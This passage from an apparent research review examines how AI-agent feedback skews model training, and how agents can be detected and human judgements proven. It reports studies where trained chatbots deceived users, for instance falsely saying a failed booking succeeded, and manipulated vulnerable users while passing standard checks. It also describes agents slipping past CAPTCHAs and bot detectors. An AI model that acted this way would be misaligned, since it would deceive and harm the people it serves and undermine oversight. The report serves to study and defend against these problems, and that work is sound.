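Training with users that behave too predictably can also produce a model that works only with those users. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained an AI to carry out tasks for a simulated user that gave nearly the same reply each time. The AI's scores with that user stayed high, but when a different model, GPT-4.1, played the user, its scores rose and then fell during training. Training with a more varied user gave lower scores at first but avoided the decline. If most of the agents using a product run on one model, the product could likewise adapt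 to that model and then perform worse when the model's maker replaces it.

Approval from AI users can still indicate what people like. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that appealed to an audience played by GPT-4o-mini. They then showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from a trained model and one from the same model before training. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so part of what appealed to the AI audience also appealed to people.

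Training made the models less honest. The share of one model's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, and the share of another model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm tested. Training on people's choices might have had the same effect, since people cannot easily spot an invented product feature either, but the experiment did not test this.

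### Could a model learn to treat agents and people differently?

Feedback from agents could change how a model behaves towards every user, or the model could learn to recognise agents and treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that something similar can happen with two kinds of simulated user.

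In their main test, simulated users told a chatbot about personal problems such as drug use or anger. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a small group, which the researchers call "gameable", gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. The chatbot had notes about each user's personality. After repeated rounds of training on the ratings, it encouraged harmful behaviour in gameable users and gave everyone else appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were gameable.

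One example had two versions of the same user, a chef who had shouted at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the chatbot urged him to look for the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original. The chatbot did not need the notes to identify gameable users. In further experiments, in which half the users were gameable, it could also learn to identify them from small differences in users' first messages or from what users wrote later in the conversation.

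An agent that accepts every edit is gameable in the same sense, because it rewards bad work as much as good. Agents may also be easy to recognise from their tidy, cooperative messages. A coding model could therefore learn to write careful code for people and do the minimum for agents, and the people who sent those agents would receive the worse code. This is an inference, since Williams and colleagues did not study agents that work for someone, but their result suggests that this could happen even if only a small share of users were agents.

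Models vary in how readily they learn to tailor answers to the user. Törnberg and colleagues trained three models on balanced political feedback that stated each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on about 19% to 24% of new questions, while Qwen did so on only 3% to 4%. The difference between the models is uncertain because each was trained only once.

If a model has no information about who is asking, it cannot treat human and agent users differently. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves a version of this for preference training. It splits each rater's bias into the average across all raters and that rater's deviation from the average. A model that sees only the prompt and the answer can learn the average but not the deviations. Suppose a fifth of the raters are agents that strongly prefer long answers, and the rest have no preference. The average preference is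 then a fifth as strong as the agents' preference, and the model can apply it to everyone.

Treating agents differently is not always bad. An agent may need a plain list of prices where a person would want an explanation, and a model that can tell them apart would keep agents' preferences out of its answers to people. The danger comes when agents reward poor work. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If one organisation used Composer mostly through agents, its version would learn mostly from them, without having to tell agents from people.

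### Does frequent retraining catch the errors?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training exposes reward hacking better than simulated training does. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people using a live product are trying to get work done and will notice when the model stops helping. Each hack therefore "becomes a bug report" that the company can use to improve its training.

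The company reports partly support this. Cursor found and fixed both of its hacks. Nie and colleagues describe their process as self-correcting, because problems such as excessive emojis and needless refusals appeared in some versions and faded within the next few. OpenAI saw that its GPT-4o update had gone wrong after only two days of wider use. But companies can report only the errors they have found, so these examples cannot show how many remain.

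The argument also depends on people noticing problems and reporting them. An agent that accepts every edit does not file bug reports, and one that collects flight prices has no reason to object to flattery. As the share of agents grows, fewer users are likely to complain about such problems. People would also not notice if the model behaved badly only towards agents.

Frequent retraining can spread an error faster, too. In the theory of repeated retraining described earlier, a 55% preference took over almost completely after 20 rounds. At five hours a round, that is just over four days. A real update probably changes a model far less than the theory assumes, but a company that retrains this often still needs to check its model against something other than the feedback it trains on. The warning about Meta's failed version 12, for example, came from comparing two separate sets of prompts.

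Another defence is to reward outcomes that a company can check, such as whether a program passes its tests, because the result does not depend on who asked for the program. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, the choice of simulated user made no significant difference to the assistant's performance in mathematics and coding. It mattered most in creative writing, where the assistant trained with the more realistic user met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements.

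Checks of this kind would also have stopped some of the manipulation that Williams and colleagues observed. In another of their tests, a chatbot learned to tell users it had made a booking when the booking system had failed, because users could not see the error and rated the chatbot highly. A reward that depended on whether the booking existed would not have reinforced that lie, whether the user was a person or an agent.

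But a check covers only what it tests. Code with its security check switched off, as in the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, can still do what the user asked. An edit may stay in a program because it is correct or because nobody looked at it. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should help if the user, human or agent, examines the result. A poem or a conversation about a bad day has no test to run, so the reward still depends on who gives it.

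## Which filtering methods hold up

The obvious way to clean up mixed feedback is to identify and remove the records that came from agents. Companies filtered out bots long before AI agents could operate a browser, and they still use mostly the same tools.

### Lists of known bots

The simplest filter compares the user-agent string that a visitor's browser sends with a list of known bots. According to Direct Message News' *Fake page views from machines keep coming despite Google Analytics bot filtering* (2026), the original filter in Google Analytics removed crawlers that identify themselves honestly, such as Google's own, but missed scrapers that pretend to be Chrome and AI agents that look like ordinary browsers.

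According to the same article, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, concluded that bots built to evade detection had caused much of the site's unusually high traffic in May and June 2025. The foundation didn't discover that human page views had fallen by 8% in a year until it reclassified the bots' traffic.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested lists and several stronger defences by sending six AI agents to fill in a form on each of a set of websites with different protections. Neither blocking by user-agent string nor robots.txt, a file that asks crawlers to stay away, stopped any of the agents. OpenClaw, the program behind Moltbook's agents, and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome (when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5) also got past everything else, including a CAPTCHA puzzle and Cloudflare's free tools.

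The "stealth" modes that are supposed to hide some agents often made them easier to spot. Browser Use, an open-source agent, passed Google's reCAPTCHA in its normal mode and failed in stealth mode. The stealth version ran on cloud servers whose addresses Google and Cloudflare had already blacklisted.

Many popular websites don't block bots from their homepages. In June 2026 the security company DataDome sent ten automated test visitors to the homepages of 21,491 popular sites. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of the sites let all ten in without a block or a challenge, and only 2.4% stopped all ten. DataDome sells bot protection, so it benefits from alarming results, and nobody has audited its figures. The test covered only homepages, and a site may have stricter checks for logins or votes. A site that lets a bot in can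 still exclude its clicks from the data later, so the 65.3% doesn't measure how many companies have contaminated feedback.

### Mouse, typing and timing

Behavioural detection examines how a visitor uses the page, rather than what it claims to be. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded seven agents and 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. The students moved the pointer in a continuous path, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the target. Some agents pasted whole sentences, and others typed with only a few milliseconds between keys.

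A classifier trained on these differences had an F1 score of 0.9994 out of 1. F1 combines the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Cloudflare's free tool fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, which identifies itself.

The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. In some of those errors it mistook one agent for another, which matters less to a company that only wants to separate agents from people. Adding technical details about the browser raised the score to at least 0.93. Even then, the classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, so it would have little data on a visitor who opened a page, voted and left.

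Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, report 100% accuracy with six agents and 30 people, but they did not test new versions of the agents. Their classifier relied on behaviour to tell apart the agents built on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, because their network traffic was almost identical.

Behavioural detection also misses people who get their answers from a chatbot, since a real person still moves the mouse. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested frequent browser tab switching as a sign of chatbot use among survey respondents. It classified 79.9% of respondents correctly, but its F1 score was only 0.545 because it missed many suspected users and wrongly flagged many others. Looking for people who finish too quickly would not help either. Suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference could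 be due to chance.

### Agents the detector has never seen

A detector on a live site will meet agents that did not exist when its developers trained it. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) took four detectors trained only on people and old-fashioned scripted bots and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome.

| Type of detector | Agent sessions classified as human |
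|---|---|
| Small neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a transformer for tabular data | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0% |

XGBoost caught every agent session, but mainly because the agents' records lacked certain scrolling and mouse events. Choudhary and colleagues consider this a lucky coincidence that may not last.

When researchers added agents to the training data as a third category, every detector they retrained recognised every agent session. Even agents that replayed real people's mouse movements were detected, because the software controlling the browser still left gaps in the stream of events. The reliance on these gaps limits the result, as does testing only one model and one automation tool. The researchers expect that agents controlling the mouse through the operating system would probably evade detection.

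Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026), in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, found that an agent evaded every check in their benchmark only when it disguised both its browser and its behaviour.

*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) also separates people, scripted bots and agents. Its four classifiers recognised all 24 visits by people who were not in the training data, and their only errors were between bots and agents. This supports giving agents a separate category, but the 24 visits came from only four people. Even if each visit had come from a different person, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of people would have about an 8% chance of making no mistakes in 24 visits.

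Some corrections require a company to know which model an agent runs on, since models favour different positions on a page. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) identified 14 models from their clicks and timing, with F1 scores of up to 0.96. When they tested whether a classifier could recognise that a model was new to it, the AUC ranged from 0.38 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier trained on models running in one agent program was close to guessing when the same models ran in another. A company that corrects for each model's habits would therefore need new training data whenever a popular agent changes its software.

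### Scoring whole accounts

A company can also judge the account behind the feedback by signals such as the account's age, a verified email address or past purchases. On Moltbook, a score of this kind separated groups of agents that behaved differently, although Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that nobody can work out who decided on any single post.

A mediocre detector can become much more accurate when it checks several sessions from each account. Suppose a detector catches 80% of agent sessions and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If the company acts only when at least three of an account's five sessions are flagged, it catches 94% of accounts used only by agents and wrongly flags about 0.1% of people.

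That calculation assumes errors are independent. If the detector mistakes someone's way of using a keyboard for an agent's, it will probably do so in every session, so collecting more sessions doesn't help.

Account scores work best against accounts registered in bulk. They work badly for delegated agents, which often use a customer's own account. A customer with ten years of purchases has an excellent score, and keeps it when she lets an AI browser shop for her. A new customer starts with a low score even if she does everything herself.

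### Screening out unusual feedback

A company that has no information about a visitor can look for unusual feedback. *ANCHOR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of cleaning up clicks for recommendation systems. One common method removes records with a high loss, meaning those the model predicts least accurately, on the assumption that they are accidents. The researchers object that such assumptions often fail on different data.

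A filter that removes records with high loss is likely to miss agents. Suppose a recommender expects 90% of customers to choose a popular jacket. Under the usual log loss formula, the loss is 0.1 for a customer who chooses it and 2.3 for one who chooses something else. If agents nearly always choose the popular jacket, the filter keeps their records and instead removes people with unusual taste. The same problem affects votes between chatbot answers, where sincere people often disagree.

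*ANCHOR* uses AI agents to simulate users who click for reasons other than preference, such as curiosity or an item's position on the page. A classifier learns to recognise these clicks, and the company then removes similar ones from its real data. This improved recommendations on three public data sets, but how well it works depends on how realistic the simulated clicks are. The method was also designed to find people's stray clicks rather than agent users.

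### Averages that resist a minority

Robust aggregation keeps every record but summarizes them with a statistic that a minority of records cannot easily shift. The best-known example is the median, the middle value when the ratings are sorted.

Suppose 80 people rate a jacket. Twenty give it three stars, 40 give it four and 20 give it five, so the mean and the median are both 4. Then 20 agents give it one star. The mean falls to 3.4, but the median is still 4. A trimmed mean that discards the lowest and highest fifths of the ratings is about 3.7.

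The median is too coarse to rank products when most have a median of four or five stars. It also gives no extra protection in a vote between two answers, because the median vote is the majority's choice. In the earlier example, where people choose answer A 55% of the time and agents choose it 30% of the time, an agent share of 20% still produces a tie.

A company can also limit the combined weight of votes that are likely to repeat one another. At a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 agent votes discussed earlier carried about as much information as 10 independent ones. If the company counts them as 10 votes alongside 8,000 from people, they move the result by 0.03 points instead of 5. But it first has to know which votes came from agents, so this method can't replace detection. There seems to be no published test of any of these summaries on feedback from people and agents together.

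### What an imperfect detector leaves behind

Suppose a company removes every vote that its detector flags, and the detector again catches 80% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of people. Of 1,000 votes, 200 come from agents and 800 from people. The detector removes 160 agent votes and 40 human ones, so agents cast 40 of the remaining 800 votes, or 5%. Answer A's share rises from 50% to 53.75%, which means the filter removes three-quarters of the error.

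The table repeats the calculation for other agent shares. People's true preference for A is 55% throughout.

| Agent share | A's share before filtering | A's share after filtering | Flagged votes that came from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54.5% | 54.9% | 75% |
| 20% | 50% | 53.75% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 50.7% | 6% |

At an agent share of 2%, the detector flags 16 agent votes and 49 human ones. About three-quarters of the votes it removes come from people, because people cast far more votes than agents do. That low share is realistic for many sites. Rijo reports that AI agents and crawlers together made 1.25% of requests to the sites of DataDome's customers.

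A detector's mistakes are unlikely to be random, so losing 49 human votes to them could do more harm than losing 49 at random, which would do little. Someone who navigates by keyboard or voice may hardly move a mouse, and dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once. Behavioural detectors look for these signs. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on undergraduates, which they acknowledge is a narrow group, so its error rate could be much higher for people who use assistive software.

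Suppose all 49 use assistive software and only 35% of them prefer A, perhaps because B is easier to follow with a screen reader. A's share is then 55.9% with the filter and 54.5% without it. The filter turns an error of half a point into one of almost a full point in the other direction, and the company no longer hears from the people for whom A works badly.

### Correcting with a verified-human sample

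A company can collect a smaller set of feedback from users it has verified as human instead of trying to clean the whole log. With an agent share of 20%, a log of 10,000 mixed votes puts A at 50%, which is 5 points too low. A sample of 1,000 verified votes doesn't have this bias, and its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is 1.6 points. Even 100 verified votes would be about as accurate as the 10,000 mixed ones.

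Filtering the log with the detector described above would reduce the log's error to 1.25 points, slightly less than the verified sample's. But the company would know this only if it had verified votes to compare with the result.

The sample has to represent the product's users, and people who agree to prove that they are human may differ from those who refuse. The sample also leaves few votes per category when a company needs results for each kind of request. If the 1,000 votes are split evenly across 20 kinds, each gets only 50, with a standard error of 7 points. The mixed log, with 500 votes for each kind, would then be more accurate despite its bias.

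Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a way to use both. Their method combines a small set of trusted answers with a much larger set of a model's predictions. Applied to this problem, the company would first train a model on the mixed log to predict which answer wins a comparison. *PERRY* (2025) describes the general calculation, which for votes amounts to

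estimate = average prediction in the large set + average of (verified vote − prediction) in the verified set

Suppose the model predicts that A wins 50% of the comparisons in the large set and 50% of the comparisons that verified people judged. Those people actually chose A 55% of the time, so the correction adds 5 points and the estimate becomes 55%. The model learned the agents' habits, but the resulting error is in both sets of predictions and cancels out.

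The better the model predicts individual votes, the more the large set adds. If its predictions account for half of the variation in people's votes, the standard error falls from 1.6 points to about 1.2, as if the company had 1,800 verified votes. If they account for a tenth, which is more plausible because votes are so noisy, it falls only to 1.5.

Bad predictions can make the result worse than using the verified votes alone. If the model picked a winner at random for each comparison, the standard error would rise to 2.3 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the predictions and setting the weight from the data, so that poor predictions count less.

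The guarantee holds however biased the model is, but it has other conditions:

- The verified set and the large set must contain the same mix of comparisons. If agents mostly ask about flight prices and people mostly ask for help with writing, a large set that includes the agents' requests answers the wrong question.
- The company must not measure the model's errors on the same votes it used to train the model. If it has to train on verified votes, it can split them in half. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) instead rotates the votes between training and checking, which gave narrower and more stable margins of error in its tests.

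Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated the method on data from fields such as astronomy, genomics and census analysis. Feedback from a live product changes faster, so a company would have to keep collecting verified votes as its users and their agents change.

### Delete, down-weight or separate?

Once a detector has flagged some records, the company still has to decide what to do with them. With an agent share of 20% and the same detector, 160 of the flagged votes come from agents and 40 from people. A gets 35% of the flagged votes and 53.75% of the unflagged votes.

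| What the company does with flagged votes | Its estimate of A's share among people |
|---|---|
| Counts them fully | 50% |
| Counts each as a fifth of a vote | 52.9% |
| Deletes them | 53.75% |
| Uses the detector's error rates to separate the groups | 55% |

Down-weighting is a compromise that keeps some influence for the people whom the detector wrongly flagged, but also some for the agents. Although a fifth of the flagged votes here are human, giving each flagged vote a weight of one-fifth still leaves the estimate too low, because the weight applies equally to human and agent votes.

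The last row treats agents and people as two groups with separate preferences. The company knows that the unflagged votes are 95% human and the flagged ones 20% human, which gives it two equations:

0.95 × human rate + 0.05 × agent rate = 53.75%

0.20 × human rate + 0.80 × agent rate = 35%

The solution is 55% for people and 30% for agents. The company also gets the agent share from the same detector, because the detector would flag exactly 200 of 1,000 votes only if that share were 20%.

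This works only if the company knows the detector's error rates and the detector's mistakes are unrelated to how people vote. Suppose new agents appear and the detector now catches only 60% of them. A company that still assumes 80% would estimate the human rate at 53.4%. That is closer to the true rate than the 52.6% it would get by deleting the flagged votes, but it looks more exact than it is. A sample of verified humans would reveal the problem.

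A company that trains a reward model can do something similar by including a label with each vote for whether it probably came from a person or an agent. The reward model can then learn two sets of preferences, and the company can use the human set to train its chatbot. The chatbot doesn't need the label, which reduces the risk, described earlier, that it learns to do worse work for agents.

Keeping agents' records separate also preserves information that deletion would destroy. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, Cloudflare's Turnstile, an alternative to CAPTCHAs, left OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent waiting on a verification page without formally refusing it, and the agent sometimes gave up. On a real shop's website, that could lose a sale to a real customer. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, an agent called Skyvern needed up to ten minutes to book a flight, while most agents finished every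 task within three. A travel company would want to know which part of its form caused the delay, even though the record is weak evidence of where people like to fly.

Some of these failures may affect people too. Kang and colleagues explain that some agents navigate a page using its accessibility tree, a description of its buttons, links and form fields. Screen readers use the same description. If an agent abandons a purchase because the "Pay" button has no label, a blind customer may be unable to find that button either.

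## Which provenance methods hold up

Provenance is evidence that arrives with a record about which person or software produced it, whereas a filter guesses the source from the record itself. For a four-star rating of a jacket, a shop would want to know which software sent the rating, whether the account belongs to a real person, and whether that person chose the four stars.

Who owns an account, whether an agent submitted the rating, and who chose the rating each need separate proof. A customer with a verified account can let an agent choose the star rating, and an agent that identifies itself honestly can submit a rating that its owner dictated.

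### Names that anyone can copy

The user-agent string is the easiest evidence to get about which software sent a request, but the sender can put any name in it. For *81.8% of My “AI Assistant” Traffic Was Fake*, Duane Forrester checked two weeks of logs from a newly launched website. Thirty-three requests carried names such as ChatGPT-User, which AI companies use when an assistant fetches a page for someone in real time. Forrester compared each request's address with the lists of addresses that the AI companies publish. Six requests matched and 27 (81.8%) did not.

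The test is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 91%, and even that range assumes the requests were independent, although one scanner can send many. Forrester presents the figure as a baseline for one site. The fakes also looked for files such as secrets.yaml, where careless site owners keep passwords. Software like that inflates visit counts but is unlikely to rate products such as jackets.

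Checking addresses can also give wrong results. Of 36 requests presented as coming from Perplexity's crawler, 24 failed the check, but some of those may have been real because Perplexity sometimes uses addresses outside its own list. Forrester's script therefore had a third result, "unverifiable", for requests it could not settle.

For feedback, mistaking an agent for a person matters more than the opposite error, because an agent that looks like an ordinary browser can click and rate unnoticed. Perplexity's Comet appears in logs as Chrome, and TollBit (2025), a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, found that the developer tools Firecrawl and Browserless do too. IP address lists don't help with a browser like Comet, because it runs on the customer's computer and uses the customer's connection.

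Fingerprint, which sells device identification, surveyed 300 leaders at US financial firms (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors*). Of these, 79% said they had detected malicious bots posing as AI assistants or search crawlers. Although 95% were confident that they could tell real assistants from fakes, only 45% said they caught and stopped the fakes in real time. The survey counts firms, so it does not show what share of traffic is fake.

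### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that adds a signature to each request an agent sends. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. The agent's operator creates a private key, which it keeps, and a linked public key, which it shares. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but an impostor can't forge one because that requires the private key.

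1. The operator publishes its public key at a web address, for example on the domain agent.example.
2. When the agent sends a request to a shop, it uses the private key to sign the shop's name, the address of the public key, the current time and an expiry time.
3. The shop fetches the public key from that address and keeps a copy for later requests.
4. The shop checks the signature. If it is valid, the shop can log the request under agent.example.

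A valid signature proves that someone with agent.example's private key signed the request. It does not show whether the operator is honest, whom the agent works for or which model it runs on. A shop needs to know the model if it wants to correct for each model's habits. The draft lets agents sign extra information, so operators could choose to include the model's name.

The minimum signature also does not cover the contents of a submitted form. If a system between the agent and the shop changed four stars to one, the signature would still be valid. Anyone who copied the signature could attach it to other requests to the same shop until it expired, and the draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. An agent can reduce both risks by signing the page address and a digest, a short code calculated from the form's contents. Shops that collect ratings from agents should ask them to sign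 both the address and the digest.

A visitor that sends no signature may still be an agent. Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing about the sender of an unsigned request, because most requests carry no signature. Suppose 40 of a shop's 1,000 visits come from agents and half of those visits are signed. The shop can confidently label 20 visits as coming from agents, but 20 of the remaining 980 also come from agents. Those 20 may be from the agents whose operators most want to avoid notice.

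A few large companies have started to adopt signatures. According to *web-bot-auth*, a guide on a personal blog, OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent and Google is experimenting with signatures. Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and the hosting company Vercel can check them. More than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, according to Weiss and colleagues, so many sites could use signatures without building anything themselves. The guide gives 30 April 2026 as the deadline for submitting the finished specifications, but in September the main document was still a working-group draft. The draft lists a public demonstration server, but it belongs to Cloudflare, which employs one of the draft's two authors, so it is not an independent test.

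Agents that run on their maker's servers are the easiest to cover, because the private key can stay on those servers. They also make up a large part of detected agent traffic. Abu-Fadel reports that DataDome counted 58.2 million requests from browser agents in September 2026, including 27.4 million from ChatGPT's cloud browser and 19.5 million from Meta's new agent, Muse. If OpenAI and Meta signed all their agents' requests, sites could label about 81% of the total. The total excludes any agents that DataDome did not recognise.

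Operators have reasons both to sign their agents and to stay anonymous. Labels make agents easier to block, as in the earlier test of Cloudflare's free tool, and Perplexity refused to label Comet. But 40% of the leaders in Fingerprint's survey said their main fear was losing customers by blocking a legitimate assistant. If signed agents got through checks that stopped unsigned ones, more operators would probably sign.

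### Evidence of a person

Nearly every shop already has logins and payment records, so these are the easiest evidence to get that a person is behind an account. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, consider them weak because one person can easily get several email addresses and phone numbers, and virtual cards have made credit card checks less useful. A payment is better evidence than an email address because it shows that somebody's money was spent. But an agent working in a customer's browser has the customer's login and can often use the saved card.

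Device attestation uses a chip in a phone or computer to sign a statement that the device is genuine and, in some systems, that nobody has altered the app. Apple and Google both offer app makers a version of this. Attestation makes it harder to run thousands of fake phones on one server, but it cannot show who is using a real one. AI agents and click farms can both pass by using genuine phones. Attestation requires no effort from customers, which gives app makers a reason to use it, but it can shut out people with old or modified devices.

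A personhood credential is a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to trace a person's activity from one website to another, even if the issuer and the websites work together.

A personhood credential relies on AI systems being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography. A government could, for example, issue one to everyone with a tax number. When the holder signs up for a website, their phone produces a mathematical proof that they have a valid credential that hasn't been used on that site before. The site receives a pseudonym that works only there. If it bans that pseudonym, the person can't open another account with the same credential.

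Limiting accounts would make the biggest difference where a few people control many agents. Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners. Allowing one account per credential would have left one agent for each owner, and any votes would have come from different people or their agents.

The best-known working system is World ID, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A device called the Orb photographs a person's eyes and face and turns the iris pattern into a code to check that the person has not enrolled before. The trade news site Biometric Update reports that 18 million people, about one in 450 worldwide, had enrolled by April 2026 and had used their credentials 150 million times, or about eight times each. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the video service Zoom and the financial firms Bain Capital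 and VanEck were adopting it in October 2026.

Snow (2026) explains in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that World recruited many of its early users in poorer countries by offering them its cryptocurrency. A shop that relied on World ID to verify that its feedback came from humans would therefore hear from an unusual group of customers.

### Verified people who hand over their accounts

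People verify at an Orb only once, according to a description from the company behind the device in the research firm Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. The check shows that a person enrolled, but not who uses the credential a year later.

People sell access to verified accounts. Biometric Update's *ID renting big problem for gig economy* describes a 2026 report by TransUnion, a credit agency that sells identity checks, in which one in four gig workers had rented or sold access to their accounts. Gig accounts earn money, so the rate is probably much lower for accounts that only leave ratings. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* repeats reports that buyers in China paid people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere as little as $30 for an iris scan. Worldcoin replied that the main problem was people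 selling verified World IDs through unofficial apps.

Even a credential that people can sell makes cheating more expensive. In the simulated attack on Arena described earlier, the attacker had to submit about 45,000 questions to move the second-placed model to first. If Arena allowed each credential 100 questions, the attacker would need 450 credentials. At $30 each, those would cost $13,500, compared with an estimated $440 for an attack with no defences. A cap would also stop Arena's most active honest voters from voting as often as they like.

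A cap does much less about delegated agents, because a customer can sign in with her own credential and let her AI browser take over, without anyone buying a credential. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a website may struggle to notice a handover after sign-up, and suggest looking for signs such as round-the-clock activity. Those signs are a form of behavioural detection and are prone to the same errors. They also recommend that credentials expire or that holders periodically prove themselves again, which works better against theft and resale than against a customer who is happy to repeat the check for her agent.

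Another approach is to let people delegate openly. World's AgentKit, launched in March 2026, lets a verified person register one or more agents. Each agent can prove that a unique person is behind it without revealing who. The crypto news site Unchained lists Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw among the agents AgentKit supports. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a legal counterpart, a right for customers to let software use their accounts. The software could do only what the customer had authorised, and the customer could withdraw permission at any time.

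Open delegation would help a company count feedback properly. If a thousand agents prove they belong to the same person, the company can give them a single vote. Customers would have a reason to register their agents if websites blocked unregistered ones. World makes this argument, and EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that World cited Amazon's decision to block the agent Muse soon after its launch. World would benefit if websites demanded proof that an agent belongs to a person.

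Adler and colleagues suggest that once trustworthy agents can prove who is behind them, people may become suspicious of agents that don't. This could happen when most honest agents have such proof. But World ID has 18 million holders, so most people who use agents can't provide such proof yet, and its absence isn't a sign of bad intent.

### Did the person make this judgement?

AgentKit can show that an agent belongs to a real customer, but not that the customer chose the four-star rating, which is what the shop needs evidence of.

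Payment companies have a similar problem, because a customer's agent might buy the wrong thing. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol addresses this by turning the customer's approval into a signed "mandate" tied to the exact contents of the transaction. An extension by Lan and colleagues ensures that each mandate works only once.

A shop could adapt this design for ratings. The customer's phone would show "four stars for the blue waterproof jacket" and ask for a fingerprint. The phone would then sign a record of the product, the number of stars and the time, and the shop would accept each signature only once. An agent could still fill in the form, but it couldn't submit a rating that the customer hadn't approved.

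A customer can approve a rating without forming an opinion, though. If the agent suggests four stars and the customer taps "confirm" without thinking, the signature is valid but the judgement is still the agent's. People have a reason to read a payment request, because a mistake costs them money, but they lose nothing by approving a careless rating. The shop could reduce this problem by leaving the stars blank on the confirmation screen, so that the customer has to choose them.

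The shop also has to decide how strictly to check who is confirming. Nusca explains that World ID users on Zoom verify themselves with their phone camera, and an app compares the result with the encrypted record from the Orb. Requiring this check for each rating would make a purchased credential less useful. Companies on Zoom can save the check for sensitive calls, but few customers would bother with it to rate a jacket.

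Every extra step reduces the number of ratings. Adler and colleagues note that users generally dislike authentication and that some may skip a credential that is too much trouble. A shop can measure the loss by asking a random half of its customers for confirmation. Suppose 100,000 customers who aren't asked leave 1,000 ratings and 100,000 who are asked leave 600, a drop of 40%. If the average rating is also lower among those asked, at 4.1 stars instead of 4.3, the shop can't tell whether agents that give high ratings dropped out or satisfied customers didn't bother to confirm.

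Confirmation can't cover implicit feedback, because nobody would approve every click and scroll with a fingerprint. Evidence about individual judgements will therefore exist only for ratings, votes and a few important actions such as purchases.

A supervised panel gives stronger evidence than a confirmation screen. The company recruits people, checks their identity and watches them use the product, in person or by video. If the company also provides the computer, it knows which software is running, who is using it and whether that person asked a chatbot for the answer. The review of online surveys discussed earlier also rates supervised studies as safer.

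The main drawbacks of a supervised panel are the time it takes and the loss of privacy. If each comparison takes three minutes, a panel needs 50 hours to produce 1,000 votes, and somebody has to watch. People may rate differently when they know they're being watched. Panel members also don't know some things that real users do, such as whether a piece of code worked on the user's own website. A panel is therefore better for checking a product's ordinary feedback than for replacing it.

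### Objections about anonymity and exclusion

The most common objection to proof of personhood is that it could end anonymity online. Someone who must scan an iris or show a passport before criticising a product, an employer or a government may keep quiet. Adler and colleagues reply that a well-designed credential reveals only that its holder is a person, and that websites might otherwise demand something worse, such as a full identity check. Two of the three lead authors worked at OpenAI, but their paper does not recommend any particular system.

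Their reply depends on people believing it, because someone who fears exposure will stay silent even if the mathematics is sound. They also concede that credentials don't reduce the tracking websites already do through browsers. The benefit is limited for a shop's customers, because the shop knows the name and address of anyone who has had a jacket delivered. An anonymous credential protects people much more on a discussion site or a site like Arena.

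Biometric systems raise a further worry because people can't replace their eyes. An article from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a US defence research institute, argues that an Orb verification is permanent even if the company keeps only codes derived from the iris. World says that it keeps no central database of individuals and that outsiders can inspect its code, but Snow reports that at least ten countries have banned or investigated the company. Adler and colleagues suggest independent audits and a right for users to have their data deleted.

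Credentials can also shut people out. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may find it hard to get or keep a credential. A hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. Adler and colleagues propose making credentials optional for basic services and having many issuers that accept different kinds of proof, so that no single institution decides who counts as a person.

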